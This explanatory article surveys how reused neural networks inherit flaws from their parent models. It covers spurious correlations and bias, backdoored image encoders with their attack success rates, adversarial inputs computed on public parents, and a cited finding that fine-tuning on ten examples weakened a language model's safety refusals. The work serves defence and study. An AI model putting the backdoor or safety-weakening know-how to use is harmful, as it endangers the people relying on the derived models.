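# How reused neural networks inherit behaviour from their parent models: feature extraction, fine-tuning, distillation, pruning and quantization

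## What are the ways of reusing a trained network, and what can be inherited?

In machine learning, model reuse means making a new neural network (the derived model) from one that has already been trained (the parent model). Reuse saves a great deal of money and data, but the derived model may inherit behaviour that its makers did not choose and may never have checked for, such as a prejudice about skin colour or a planted fault.

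A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with a set of stored numbers, the weights, and sends the result to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) describes an image model as usually having a long run of early layers, which absorbs most of the training, and a small last part, which carries out the final task, such as naming the object in the picture. The large part is called the encoder and the small part the head. The encoder produces a list of numbers, the features, which summarise the picture. The head turns the features into one score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities.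 If x is the input, e the encoder and h the head, the network computes f(x) = h(e(x)).

Training such a network from scratch is expensive. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million, according to *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Smaller users can also lack the computing power to train one. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), three of the twelve practitioners interviewed gave this as a reason for reusing models. Many trained models are available for reuse. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026).

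### Five kinds of reuse

Suppose a conservation group downloads a public image model, trained on photographs of everyday objects, to sort its trail-camera pictures into deer, foxes, badgers and so on.

With feature extraction, the group keeps every layer of the encoder unchanged and replaces the old head with a new one trained on its own labelled animal photographs. No head can recover a detail that the encoder fails to capture, and if the encoder gives too much weight to the background, every head trained on top receives features skewed towards the background.

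Fine-tuning continues the training on the animal photographs and can change some or all of the parent's weights. The group would normally replace the head too, since the old one's categories are wrong for the new task. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small "low-rank" addition, which takes far fewer numbers to store than the weights. Removing the addition restores the parent's original weights.

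Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the parent, called the teacher. If the group has an accurate but slow animal sorter, it can run unlabelled trail-camera pictures through it, record the probabilities, and train a small, fast network to reproduce them, using one of several loss functions. The teacher's weights are not copied to the student. The student may start from random weights or from those of another pretrained network, its base model. In the second case it has two ancestors, because the base model supplies its starting weights and the teacher supplies the outputs it learns to imitate.

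Pruning removes parts of a trained network, which can be single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Attention heads are the units that many modern networks use to relate one part of the input to another. The group might prune its finished sorter to fit on the chip inside the camera, then briefly train what is left to repair the damage.

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Developers usually release models in a 16-bit format, which we treat here as full precision. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) gives 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers as typical targets. The animal sorter would need roughly half as much memory at 8 bits and a quarter as much at 4 bits.

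| Kind of reuse | What passes from the parent | New data | Does the task change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Encoder weights, kept exactly | Labelled examples for the new head | Usually |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, altered by training; with LoRA, kept exactly plus a trained addition | Examples of the new task or subject | Often |
| Distillation | Outputs only | Inputs for the teacher to answer; labels optional | Usually not |
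| Pruning | The surviving weights, kept or lightly retrained | None, or a sample for repair | No |
| Quantization | All weights, rounded | None, or a small sample for choosing the rounding | No |

The second column matters most for inheritance. Copying a parent's weights copies its response to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Copying its outputs seems to transfer less, because it captures only the parent's answers to the particular inputs it was given. Suppose the parent has a fault that appears only on pictures containing a small yellow square. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the fault, whether or not anyone has seen such a picture. In distillation, the student gets no direct example of the fault if none of the transfer pictures contains a yellow square.

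The field's terminology partly obscures this difference. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, which excludes a student trained from random weights on a teacher's answers. A wider definition that includes such students is more useful here, because a student can closely resemble its teacher without sharing any weights.

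Luan and colleagues measured how much more closely a reused network resembles its parent than an independently trained one does. For each of four parents, they made eight copies by methods that keep the structure and the task, such as fine-tuning and pruning, and trained forty other networks independently for the same task. They then ran 1,000 ordinary inputs through all of them and compared the last layer's outputs. The copies' outputs were closer to the parent's than the independent networks' outputs were. In the researchers' explanation, independent training can settle on very different weights that do the job equally well, whereas reuse looks for new weights near the old ones. The experiment measured overall resemblance, so it doesn't show which particular behaviours a derived model keeps.

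Pruning, quantization and usually distillation are forms of compression, which aims to preserve a model's behaviour while using less memory or computation. Any change in behaviour therefore counts as damage. Feature extraction and fine-tuning are forms of transfer, where the goal is new behaviour and anything inherited besides the useful features is a side effect. Whether inheritance is desirable thus depends on the purpose of reuse. Developers who quantize a language model want it to keep refusing to help build a bomb, but those who fine-tune an animal classifier would rather it stopped relying on the background of the image.

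### What may come through

A reused network may inherit several kinds of behaviour from its parent. One is reliance on a spurious correlation, a link in the training data that does not hold in general, as when a network recognises cows by the grass under them. Social biases work similarly but concern people. For example, a model may perform worse for one skin tone or associate a more hostile tone with one nationality. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the common term "bias transfer" for the spread of such biases from a pretrained to a fine-tuned model, and notes that most research on it concerns language, with little on images.

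Two further types concern security. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing misses it. An adversarial weakness, which nobody has to plant, lets an attacker compute a tiny change to an input that makes the network answer wrongly. When the parent is public, the attacker can compute the change on the parent and try it on the derived model.

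A derived language model may also keep or lose the effects of its parent's deliberate training. Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, a derived model may reveal it again.

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) raised an early concern that covers many of these types in a position paper, *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*. They coined "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm that flaws in huge pretraining datasets do to the tasks people later build on the resulting models. Their examples from earlier work included a 2022 study that, in their summary, reported about a 50 percent chance that a fine-tuned model inherits adversarial and backdoor weaknesses from its parent. They also warned that fine-tuning may hide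 a flaw without removing it.

The examples in that paper show different problems. One is a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on ten training examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, weakened a language model's safety training, so the derived model lost something its parent had. Another is the drop of about 18 percent in GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions in languages other than English, which concerns only a parent model. The paper's formal definition is more precise than its list of examples, because it says the harm depends on both the pretraining data and method and the downstream data and method. A flaw in a derived model might therefore come from either stage, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

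### How to tell inheritance from coincidence

Testing whether a derived model inherited a flaw requires the parent, the derived model and a control model trained on the same downstream data without that parent. If the parent and the derived model both have the flaw and the control does not, the parent is the likely source.

Suppose the conservation group's fine-tuned sorter mislabels 20 percent of foxes photographed in snow, and the public parent is known to use snow as a cue. The sorter may have inherited this error, but estimating how much comes from the parent requires a control trained on the same trail-camera pictures. If the control mislabels 18 percent, the parent adds about two percentage points, and the pictures alone are enough to produce the rest. In general, the parent's estimated contribution is the derived model's rate minus the control's rate.

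*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measures how much image classifiers rely on where things appear in a picture. It compares a pretrained parent, models fine-tuned from that parent and models trained from scratch on the same data. The models trained from scratch had slightly more of this bias than the fine-tuned ones. Without them in the comparison, someone could easily have concluded that the fine-tuned models inherited the bias from their parent.

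Models fine-tuned from different parents can also pick up the same bias from their fine-tuning data. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) studied Bengali language models and found that certain fine-tuning datasets always pushed the bias in the same direction, whichever parent was used. One dataset produced models biased toward Bangladeshis, and another produced models biased toward Indians. The study also found cases that the dataset alone could not explain.

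Testing the parent model is not a safe substitute for testing the derived model. *From Global to Local* (2025) examined CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, and compared the parent's performance gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people with the gap in later tasks. When a parent did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people, the derived model did not reliably give better answers to questions about such pictures. The relationship was no more consistent for gaps between men and women.

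Controls have weaknesses. A network trained from scratch is usually less accurate than a fine-tuned one, as the position-bias experiment also found, so a difference between the two may reflect accuracy rather than inheritance. Training is also partly random, so a single control may be unrepresentative; Luan and colleagues trained forty independent networks for each parent. A flaw that also appears in the control could still have been inherited, because the parent and the downstream data may each be enough to cause it.

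One remedy is to fine-tune each of several parents on each of several datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases in language models, meaning systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. The researchers swapped the fine-tuning data between models with different parents, scored each result on thirty biases and checked which models resembled one another. Models that shared a parent were more alike than models that shared fine-tuning data, and this also held for two further families, Llama 2 and Mistral.

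*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions roughly doubled its total bias proportion, from 17.8 percent in the pretrained parent to 35.8 percent. Biases that persisted when the question was reframed were more likely to favour the same answer as the parent, while shallower ones more often came from the fine-tuning. This study and the earlier one measured different biases in different models, but their results are compatible, because a parent can determine much of the pattern of a model's biases while later training adds many others.

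The comparison is simpler for compression because rounding a model's weights involves little or no new data that could introduce a flaw, so the compressed model can be compared mainly with its parent. Distillation, however, needs a control, such as a student trained on the same inputs with answers from a different teacher.

### How common each kind is

Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, read the code of 401 open-source projects on GitHub and traced 1,059 uses of pretrained models. They classed 59 percent of the reuse pipelines as oriented to feature extraction (the model produces features that another component uses), 21 percent as discriminative (the model makes a prediction, such as a class label) and 20 percent as generative. Pipelines in the first group may include fine-tuning, so the models' weights did not necessarily stay fixed. The code dates from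 February 2024 and most of the models from 2019 to 2022, so the share of generative use is probably higher now.

Adaptation is also the most common form of reuse in the natural sciences. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,833 natural-science papers that reuse a network. It found that about 70 percent modified the network for a different task, and about 17 percent mainly converted it to run in another computing framework.

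Fine-tuning is the most common way of reusing models on Hugging Face. Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the models they examined had no label for the method of reuse. After they inferred the missing labels, fine-tuning accounted for 57 percent of the lines of descent. Longpre and colleagues instead weighted models by downloads, using a hand-labelled sample of the most popular ones from 2020 to 2025. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21 percent of downloads, continued pretraining (further training on general data) for 16 percent and quantization for 4 percent.

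Quantized models rose from 1.1 percent of downloads in 2023 to 12.2 percent in 2025. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted eighteen direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model, of which five were fine-tuned and thirteen were quantized. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that quantization was common for language models but still rare for vision models. It also found that makers of generative models mostly used LoRA and similar additions, while makers of classifiers almost always fine-tuned the weights themselves.

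Distillation and pruning are harder to count. None of the practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed in 2023 described distilling a model. In *Ecosystem of Large Language Models for Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) used 2023 data to take a census of 366 models for programming tasks, and found 205 cases of fine-tuning, 32 of quantization and 12 of distillation. The real share of distillation is probably larger, because a developer can train a student on a teacher's answers without saying so, and the student's weights need not include a copy of the teacher's. Neither that census nor the one by Longpre and colleagues has a separate category for pruning.

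## What passes through when the parent is used as a fixed feature extractor?

With feature extraction, the derived model computes h(f(x)) for an input x, where f now stands for the frozen encoder alone and h for the new head. The head receives only the features f(x), not the picture itself, which limits what retraining the head can repair.

### What a new head can and cannot undo

If the encoder gives two pictures the same features, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), then h(f(x₁)) = h(f(x₂)) for every head h. If it maps stoats and weasels to the same features, no head can tell them apart, however many labelled pictures of stoats the conservation group collects. Pictures whose features are close but not identical are also hard to separate. A linear head computes a score w·f(x) + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The scores of two pictures differ by at most the length of w times the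 distance between their features, so the head needs large weights to separate pictures with similar features, and large weights also magnify noise.

Suppose that some pattern makes the encoder output the same feature vector v, whatever else the picture shows. Every picture with the pattern then gets the same answer, h(v), even if the group trains its head only on clean photographs. Training a different head may change that answer from fox to badger, but it will still be the same for all of these pictures.

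An unwanted attribute is easier to deal with when it has its own direction. Suppose the encoder produces one feature for the animal's shape (+1 for a fox, −1 for a badger) and another for the background (+2 for snow, −2 for bare ground). A linear head with no constant term labels the animal a fox when its score is positive. In the group's first dataset, every fox stands in snow and every badger on bare ground. The head's weights start at zero and are trained to reduce the squared error, with targets of +1 for foxes and −1 for badgers. They end at 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for background. If the group adds equal numbers of badgers in snow and foxes on bare ground, the same training ends at 1 for shape and 0 for background.

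| Picture | Features (shape, snow) | Score after the first dataset | Score after the balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in snow | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Badger on bare ground | (−1, −2) | −1.0 | −1 |
| Badger in snow | (−1, 2) | 0.6 (wrong) | −1 |
| Fox on bare ground | (1, −2) | −0.6 (wrong) | 1 |

Both heads use the same encoder, which responds more strongly to snow than to shape. The first head relies on snow because its training data contains no evidence that snow is uninformative. Because the features a head relies on depend on its training data, retraining only the last layer on balanced data is a common remedy for spurious correlations. This dependence may also help explain why *From Global to Local* found that skin-tone gaps in CLIP did not reliably predict gaps in later tasks.

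Balanced data helps only if the encoder keeps the two attributes separate. Suppose it outputs a single feature, the sum of shape (+1 for a fox, −1 for a badger) and background (+1 for snow, −1 for bare ground). A badger in snow and a fox on bare ground both come out at 0, so no head can distinguish them.

### Backdoored encoders

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, trained clean heads on image encoders that carried backdoors from five published attacks. All the encoders used ResNet-18, a small architecture, and the new tasks included reading road signs and house numbers. The attack success rate was the share of pictures on which adding the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer. This rate ranged from 80 to 99.6 percent for two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE, each tested on the same six combinations of pretraining data and task. One road-sign model classified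 81 percent of ordinary signs correctly and gave the attacker's answer on 99.6 percent of signs with the trigger.

The other three attacks succeeded on 6.5 to 58 percent of pictures. They only contaminate the encoder's pretraining data, whereas BadEncoder and DRUPE alter its weights directly, which probably brings the triggered features closer to a single point. The backdoor may contribute little to some of the low success rates. In one ten-class task the rate was 9.9 percent, but the model misclassified 48 percent of ordinary pictures, so mistakes alone would put about 5 percent of pictures into any given wrong class.

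A backdoor in a finished model can also come from the new training data. When Zhang and colleagues paired a clean encoder with new training data in which a fifth of one class carried a trigger, the simplest attack succeeded 92 percent of the time. When the encoder and the new data carried different triggers, the encoder's trigger was consistently more effective.

A new head cannot remove the trigger's effect, so a defence has to change the encoder or correct its output. Zhang and colleagues changed the encoder. Their method selects a small set of downstream pictures that are very probably clean, then deliberately worsens the network's performance by adjusting the settings that rescale its features. It then finds which of the encoder's channels, its separate feature detectors, do most to restore performance on the clean pictures, and treats the roughly 10 percent that contribute least as suspect.

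Removing those channels and training a new head lowered the attack success rate to about 5 percent or less in every case, but accuracy on the road-sign task fell from 81 to 64 percent. Resetting the suspect channels and retraining them together with the head worked better: attack success stayed below 4 percent, and road-sign accuracy rose to 90 percent. This version keeps only about nine-tenths of the encoder frozen. An older method, which uses no data and removes channels according to the size of their weights, failed at every setting because accuracy and attack success fell almost together.

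The alternative is to leave the encoder unchanged and check its features, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *The Platonic Defense*. Large encoders tend to represent the same pictures as similar, even when different groups trained them independently. The method therefore also runs each picture through several trusted encoders, and a small network scores how well the suspect features fit theirs. A poor fit suggests that the picture contains a trigger. A second network can shift the suspect features towards values that fit better before the head receives them. The method needs no labels or knowledge of the trigger, but the user must run the extra encoders on every picture and be confident that these encoders are clean.

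### Adversarial weakness and robustness

An attacker can use a public encoder to compute an adversarial change that moves one picture's features close to another's, without needing access to the head. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* that retraining the later layers offers little protection because each layer depends only on the output of the layer before it. Pictures with very similar features at the last frozen layer will therefore probably get similar answers.

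Their defence broke this similarity by pruning small networks until they differed greatly from the public parent, then comparing their answers with the derived model's. With five such networks, it rejected over 90 percent of manipulated pictures in tests on faces and road signs. Earlier defences rejected about 20 percent on faces and 40 percent on signs. The problem is still a concern for newer encoders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants one manipulated input to fool any model built on the same encoder, whatever its task.

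The evidence from text models is harder to interpret. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, studied classifiers built on the public text encoders GloVe and BERT. Shortening genuine news articles made a BERT-based fake-news detector label 78 percent of them as fake, and fine-tuning the encoder did not prevent this. But the detector could have learned the link between length and fakeness from its training articles. Pal and Tople accept that such unintended features may come from either the parent or the new data, so the result shows a weakness in the derived model but does not establish that it was inherited.

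A frozen encoder can also pass on resistance to attack. Suppose developers have trained an encoder so that no input change below a certain size moves its features by more than a distance ε. The score of a linear head then changes by at most ‖w‖ε, where ‖w‖ is the length of its weight vector, and the answer stays the same if the original score is further from zero than ‖w‖ε. In the fox example, the head from the balanced dataset has ‖w‖ = 1 and gives a fox in snow a score of 1. If ε is 0.3, no input change below the size limit can lower the score below 0.7.

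The group would get this protection without training its head against attacks, and would keep it as long as the encoder stayed frozen. Further training could increase ε and invalidate the guarantee. Even with a frozen encoder, a head gains little protection if its weights are large or its scores are mostly close to zero. A small ε also doesn't ensure accuracy, since an encoder could achieve it by discarding useful detail.

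### Hospital signatures in medical encoders

A parent model can pass on a flaw even when nobody has attacked it. Pathology encoders, for example, learn without labels from very large collections of microscope images of tissue. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, and the encoders learn these differences along with the biology.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how much these differences shape the features of ten public encoders. They used 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features, then counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Their robustness index is the first total divided by the second. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2.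 Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the centre from its features 99 percent of the time.

The signature caused errors in models built on the extracted features. The researchers used a simple head that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When the head was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. A fifth would come from the patch's own centre by chance, but with Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones did.

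*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 20 encoders and 34 centres and found robustness deficits in every encoder. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes an error like the fox-in-snow example but with more serious consequences, in which a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. As with adversarial robustness, a more robust encoder helps the models built on it. In Kömen and colleagues' study, using more robust encoders reduced such errors but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the same comparison found a correlation of 0.69 between an encoder's robustness and the amount of data used to pretrain it.

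Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, provide strong evidence that a head can learn to ignore the signature, at least for scanners. They trained a linear classifier to recognise five scanners from the features of slides in one patient collection, then tested it on another. It was right at least 98.6 percent of the time with each of eight encoders, so the scanner's mark lies in much the same directions for different patients. This mark affected heads trained in the usual way to predict survival in bowel cancer. Their predicted outcomes for pairs of slides from the same patient agreed only 80 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the encoder.

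Henriksen and colleagues then kept the encoders frozen and trained the heads on tissue scanned on several machines. They added one penalty for differences between the head's internal features across scans of the same tissue, and another for differences between its final predictions. Agreement rose above 95 percent for six of the eight encoders, and accuracy in predicting survival stayed similar or improved. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement for the head on Virchow2 rose from 83 to 97 percent, and its accuracy also improved. The repeated scans serve the same purpose as the badgers in snow, because they show that the scanner has no bearing on the diagnosis. Too heavy a penalty reduced accuracy, so the researchers had to tune its strength for each encoder and task.

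A simpler correction is to subtract each hospital's average features from those of its slides. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue, this reduced the accuracy of identifying a slide's hospital from 91 to 71 percent. Always guessing the most common hospital would score 52 percent. Much of the hospital signature was therefore a uniform shift in the features of each hospital's slides.

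Brain scans proved more difficult. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) took 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets and computed features with seven frozen networks and one set of hand-designed image statistics. They trained linear heads on these features to identify each scan's sequence, the type of MRI setting that determines which tissues look bright. Within a single dataset, the heads averaged 84 to 97 percent accuracy. When trained on sixteen datasets and tested on the remaining one, they reached only 44 to 55 percent with six of the eight feature sets, compared with 72 percent using features from the encoder 3DINO and 69 percent using those from SAM-Med3D.

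3DINO had the clearest dataset signature and also transferred best, so the signature did not explain the failure. Subtracting each dataset's average did not help. Luu and Tuchinov found that the directions separating one sequence from another differed between datasets. In an extreme case, a high value of some feature would mean fox in one camera's pictures and badger in another's, and no single set of linear weights would work for both cameras.

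This also explains why erasing the signature did not significantly improve transfer in any of the 32 combinations of four standard methods and eight feature sets. One of the methods, LEACE, also removed useful content, because the signature and that content partly shared the same directions. It reduced sequence accuracy within the training datasets by 14 to 24 percentage points for the seven networks, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by only 1 to 5 points.

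Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, had more success with an approach similar to one of those four. A small trainable module on top of a frozen pathology encoder suppressed hospital information while maintaining or improving disease classification. Both results can be right if hospital and disease are easier to separate in pathology features than dataset and sequence are in brain-scan features. Henriksen and colleagues had the further advantage of repeated scans of the same tissue, which collections of unrelated patients lack.

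Pretraining the encoder on the right organ did not solve the problem. The two brain-specific encoders that Luu and Tuchinov tested did not significantly outperform a network with random weights. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D had learned from scans of many organs, but with only two models in each group, the benefit of broad pretraining remains a hypothesis. If the head fails on a new dataset, Luu and Tuchinov consider adapting the encoder itself with labelled examples the practical option. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) takes a related approach, retraining ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to which medical centre an image comes from.

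## What does fine-tuning change in the parent, and what does it leave alone?

Feature extraction leaves the encoder unchanged, including its flaws. Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but it often leaves those flaws in place because training mainly corrects the errors that the new examples expose.

### Why unused directions stay put

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x directly from the input x. For an input with the correct label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the usual loss is

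(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the classifier's error on that example, so every training step adds some multiple of x to the weights. If the parent's weights are w₀ and the new inputs are x₁ to xₙ, then after any number of steps

w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

for some numbers c₁ to cₙ. Now take a direction v at right angles to all the new inputs, so that v·xᵢ = 0 for each of them. It follows that v·w = v·w₀. The derived classifier responds to v exactly as its parent did, however long the training lasts.

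Fine-tuning a linear classifier always leaves some directions untouched when there are fewer training examples than numbers in each input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and one popular flower dataset has 2,040 training pictures, so fine-tuning on that dataset would leave at least 148,488 independent directions untouched.

Suppose the conservation group's parent model has the weights w = (1, 3). The first input describes the animal's shape, and the second is 1 if the picture contains a small yellow square and 0 otherwise. As before, a positive score means fox. None of the group's pictures contains the square, so every training input has the form (x, 0). The group trains on a badger with the input (1, 0) and a target score of −1, using the squared error and a learning rate of 0.5. (The gradient of half the squared error is also a multiple of the input.)

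| Stage | Weights | Score for (1, 0), no square | Score for (1, 1), with square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| After one step | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| After two steps | (−0.5, 3) | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| End of training | (−1, 3) | −1 | 2 |

The derived model now labels the badger correctly, but adding a yellow square still changes the label to fox. A control that starts from (0, 0) ends at (−1, 0) and gives −1 with or without the square, so the square's influence comes entirely from the parent.

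### Why deep networks keep less

In a deep network, each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, and the gradient for each row of that matrix is a multiple of those features. A yellow square may have nothing in common with the training pictures at the input but share features with them a few layers later, in which case training on those pictures also changes the network's response to the square. Each training step also changes the features that later layers receive, so these side effects can grow larger with long training and high learning rates.

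Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including along unused directions. At a learning rate of 0.005 and a decay of 0.00005, which Salman and colleagues used in one fine-tuning experiment, a thousand steps of plain gradient descent would reduce the 3 in the example only to about 2.999. At 0.5 and 0.0005, values closer to those for training from scratch, ten thousand steps would reduce it to about 0.25. The optimizer matters too. Adam, a popular one, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates need not be multiples of the inputs.

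Deep networks therefore tend to follow the linear result but are not guaranteed to. In Salman and colleagues' image experiments, less of a planted bias remained after full fine-tuning than after feature extraction, and ResNet-18 kept more of it than the other architectures did.

### How much each method can overwrite

Full fine-tuning can change every weight matrix from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, with no restriction on ΔW. Partial freezing sets ΔW to zero in some layers and trains the rest. Any flaw in a frozen layer stays there, although training can change how later layers process its effects.

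LoRA can change a parent's weight matrix W₀ only by adding a low-rank product BA, which gives W = W₀ + BA in the notation of *Why Steering Works* (2026). If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from an exact copy of the parent.

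LoRA's addition to a matrix affects an input x only through the r numbers in Ax, so any input with Ax = 0 produces exactly the same output as in the parent. With k = 4,096 and r = 8, the addition has no effect along at least 4,088 independent input directions. This argument covers one layer at a time, because changes in earlier layers may alter the input to later ones. LoRA therefore leaves most of what a matrix does unchanged, but a change in a few directions may be enough to mask a behaviour.

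### How far the weights and features move

In most measurements from 2026, LoRA moves the weights less than full fine-tuning does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared the two in reinforcement learning, which rewards a language model for good outputs instead of giving it answers to copy. LoRA's total change to the weights was about a seventh as large as full fine-tuning's. Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA also left the parent's embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and its output layer unchanged. *NormTune* (2026) found that the gap in weight change was especially wide in the earlier layers, even when LoRA used a high rank of 256.

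*TopoTuner* (2026) reports less uniform results for three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Full fine-tuning changed 8 to 35 percent of the weights by more than a fixed threshold, while LoRA changed 11 to 18 percent. The average change relative to the original weights was smaller with LoRA in two of the models but larger in the third, where it was more than twice as large on one dataset. Training few numbers therefore doesn't ensure a small change, because the product BA can alter every entry of the matrix.

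The type of training also affects how the weights change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) scored the change in two Qwen2.5 language models on a scale where lower values mean more similar weights. Reinforcement learning gave scores of about 0.0014, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, gave substantially higher ones. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning makes sparse, targeted adjustments. *What Broke & Why* instead found tiny shifts spread across the network, with no weight moving by even 1 percent of the standard deviation of the parent's weights. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that reinforcement learning moved LoRA's weights faster than supervised fine-tuning did, so which method changes the weights more may depend on the set-up.

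A small change to the parent's weights can change its behaviour a lot. In *Not How Many, But Which*, training a selected subset of LoRA's weights changed the model's predicted words more per trained weight than training all of them. Chen, Raj and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on ten examples weakened a model's refusals.

Researchers use a crosscoder to compare the internal features of the parent and the derived model. A crosscoder is a small network that reconstructs both models' activity on the same text from one dictionary of features. Each feature has one vector for the parent and another for the derived model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides the length of the parent's vector by the sum of the two lengths. A result near 1 indicates a feature specific to the parent, near 0.5 a shared feature, and near 0 a feature specific to the derived model.

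Fine-tuning keeps some of the parent's features, drops others and adds new ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that comparisons between a parent and its fine-tuned version usually show all three groups. The size of each group is uncertain because crosscoders, the method used to compare the models, can err in both directions. Their training favours shared features (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026), but one common training penalty can make shared features look specific to one model (*Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

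### How many defects a fine-tuned model inherits

It is hard to tell from a model's weights whether it has a particular fault, so software researchers have tested for faults directly. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied seven kinds of adversarial attack and backdoor in image and text models. On average, between 53 and 98 percent of the malicious inputs prepared on the parent also worked against the fine-tuned model. Most weights had barely changed during fine-tuning.

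Their measure is the defect inheritance rate, the share of malicious inputs that the derived model f gets wrong. For a set S of malicious inputs x̂ with correct labels y, it is

DIR = (number of inputs in S for which f(x̂) ≠ y) / (number of inputs in S).

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* to test SeaM, which removes weights irrelevant to the new task before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two public image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on five datasets of indoor scenes, birds, flowers, human actions and dogs. They then attacked the fine-tuned networks with adversarial images computed on the parents. Networks fine-tuned the standard way inherited 73 percent of the defects on average, compared with 29 percent for ReMoS, the earlier removal method, and 16 percent for SeaM.

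| Method | ResNet-18: accuracy | ResNet-18: defects inherited | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: defects inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| ReMoS, then fine-tuning | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SeaM, then fine-tuning | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |

SeaM therefore cost about one percentage point of accuracy, and ReMoS three to six.

The rate can include mistakes unrelated to the parent. After SeaM, ResNet-18 misclassified 21 percent of ordinary test pictures and 19 percent of malicious ones, so ordinary error alone might account for the remaining mistakes on malicious pictures. After standard fine-tuning, it misclassified 20 percent of ordinary pictures and 79 percent of malicious ones, a gap far too wide for ordinary error to explain. The ReMoS study also trained control models from scratch. They had the lowest rates on the main adversarial test,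 which supports the idea that the defects are inherited, but they reached only 58 percent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

The 73 percent figure also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Qi and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the rate for ResNet-18 after standard fine-tuning fell from 79 to 44 percent. With dropout, the rate was 20 percent for ReMoS and 12 percent for SeaM.

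### Choosing which weights to drop

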